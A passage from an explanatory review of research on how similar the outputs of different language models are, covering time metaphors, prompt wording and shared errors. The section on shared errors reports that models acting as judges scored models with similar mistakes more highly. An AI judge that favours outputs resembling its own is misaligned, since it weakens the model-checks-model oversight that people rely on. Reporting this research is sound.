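Some similarity remains under this stricter test. In the original study, 61% of response pairs from the same model scored above 0.8 under one sampling method, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This is evidence of repetition within a model rather than agreement between models. The original averages for different models range from 0.71, about the same as the new baseline, to only about 0.1 above that baseline.

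Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many less common comparisons also appeared. Among 2,150 responses from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% used a river. The models clearly converge on this metaphor, but "time" drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

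Neither study has a human baseline. Comparing time to a river is ancient, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. If so, the models would be reproducing a preference in human writing, which would fit Betker's view that models approximate their datasets. If people's answers were much more varied, the convergence would need another explanation, such as similar finetuning.

The original study also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about 8 different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the responses were interchangeable, and Jiang and colleagues note that it would be 1 if each model wrote entirely differently from the rest. The models are therefore far from interchangeable. Two models can also express the same idea in recognizably different styles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide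 to Monoculture* (2026) points out that similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar ideas.

The wording of a request can change how varied the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety across all the responses more than tripled. Their measure of the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The training data and architecture were the same in both cases, so models' usual answers don't show the full range of what they can write.

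### Consequences of shared errors

Shared errors can make one model a poor check on another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. In another simulation, where each firm had one position, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people will be shut out completely.
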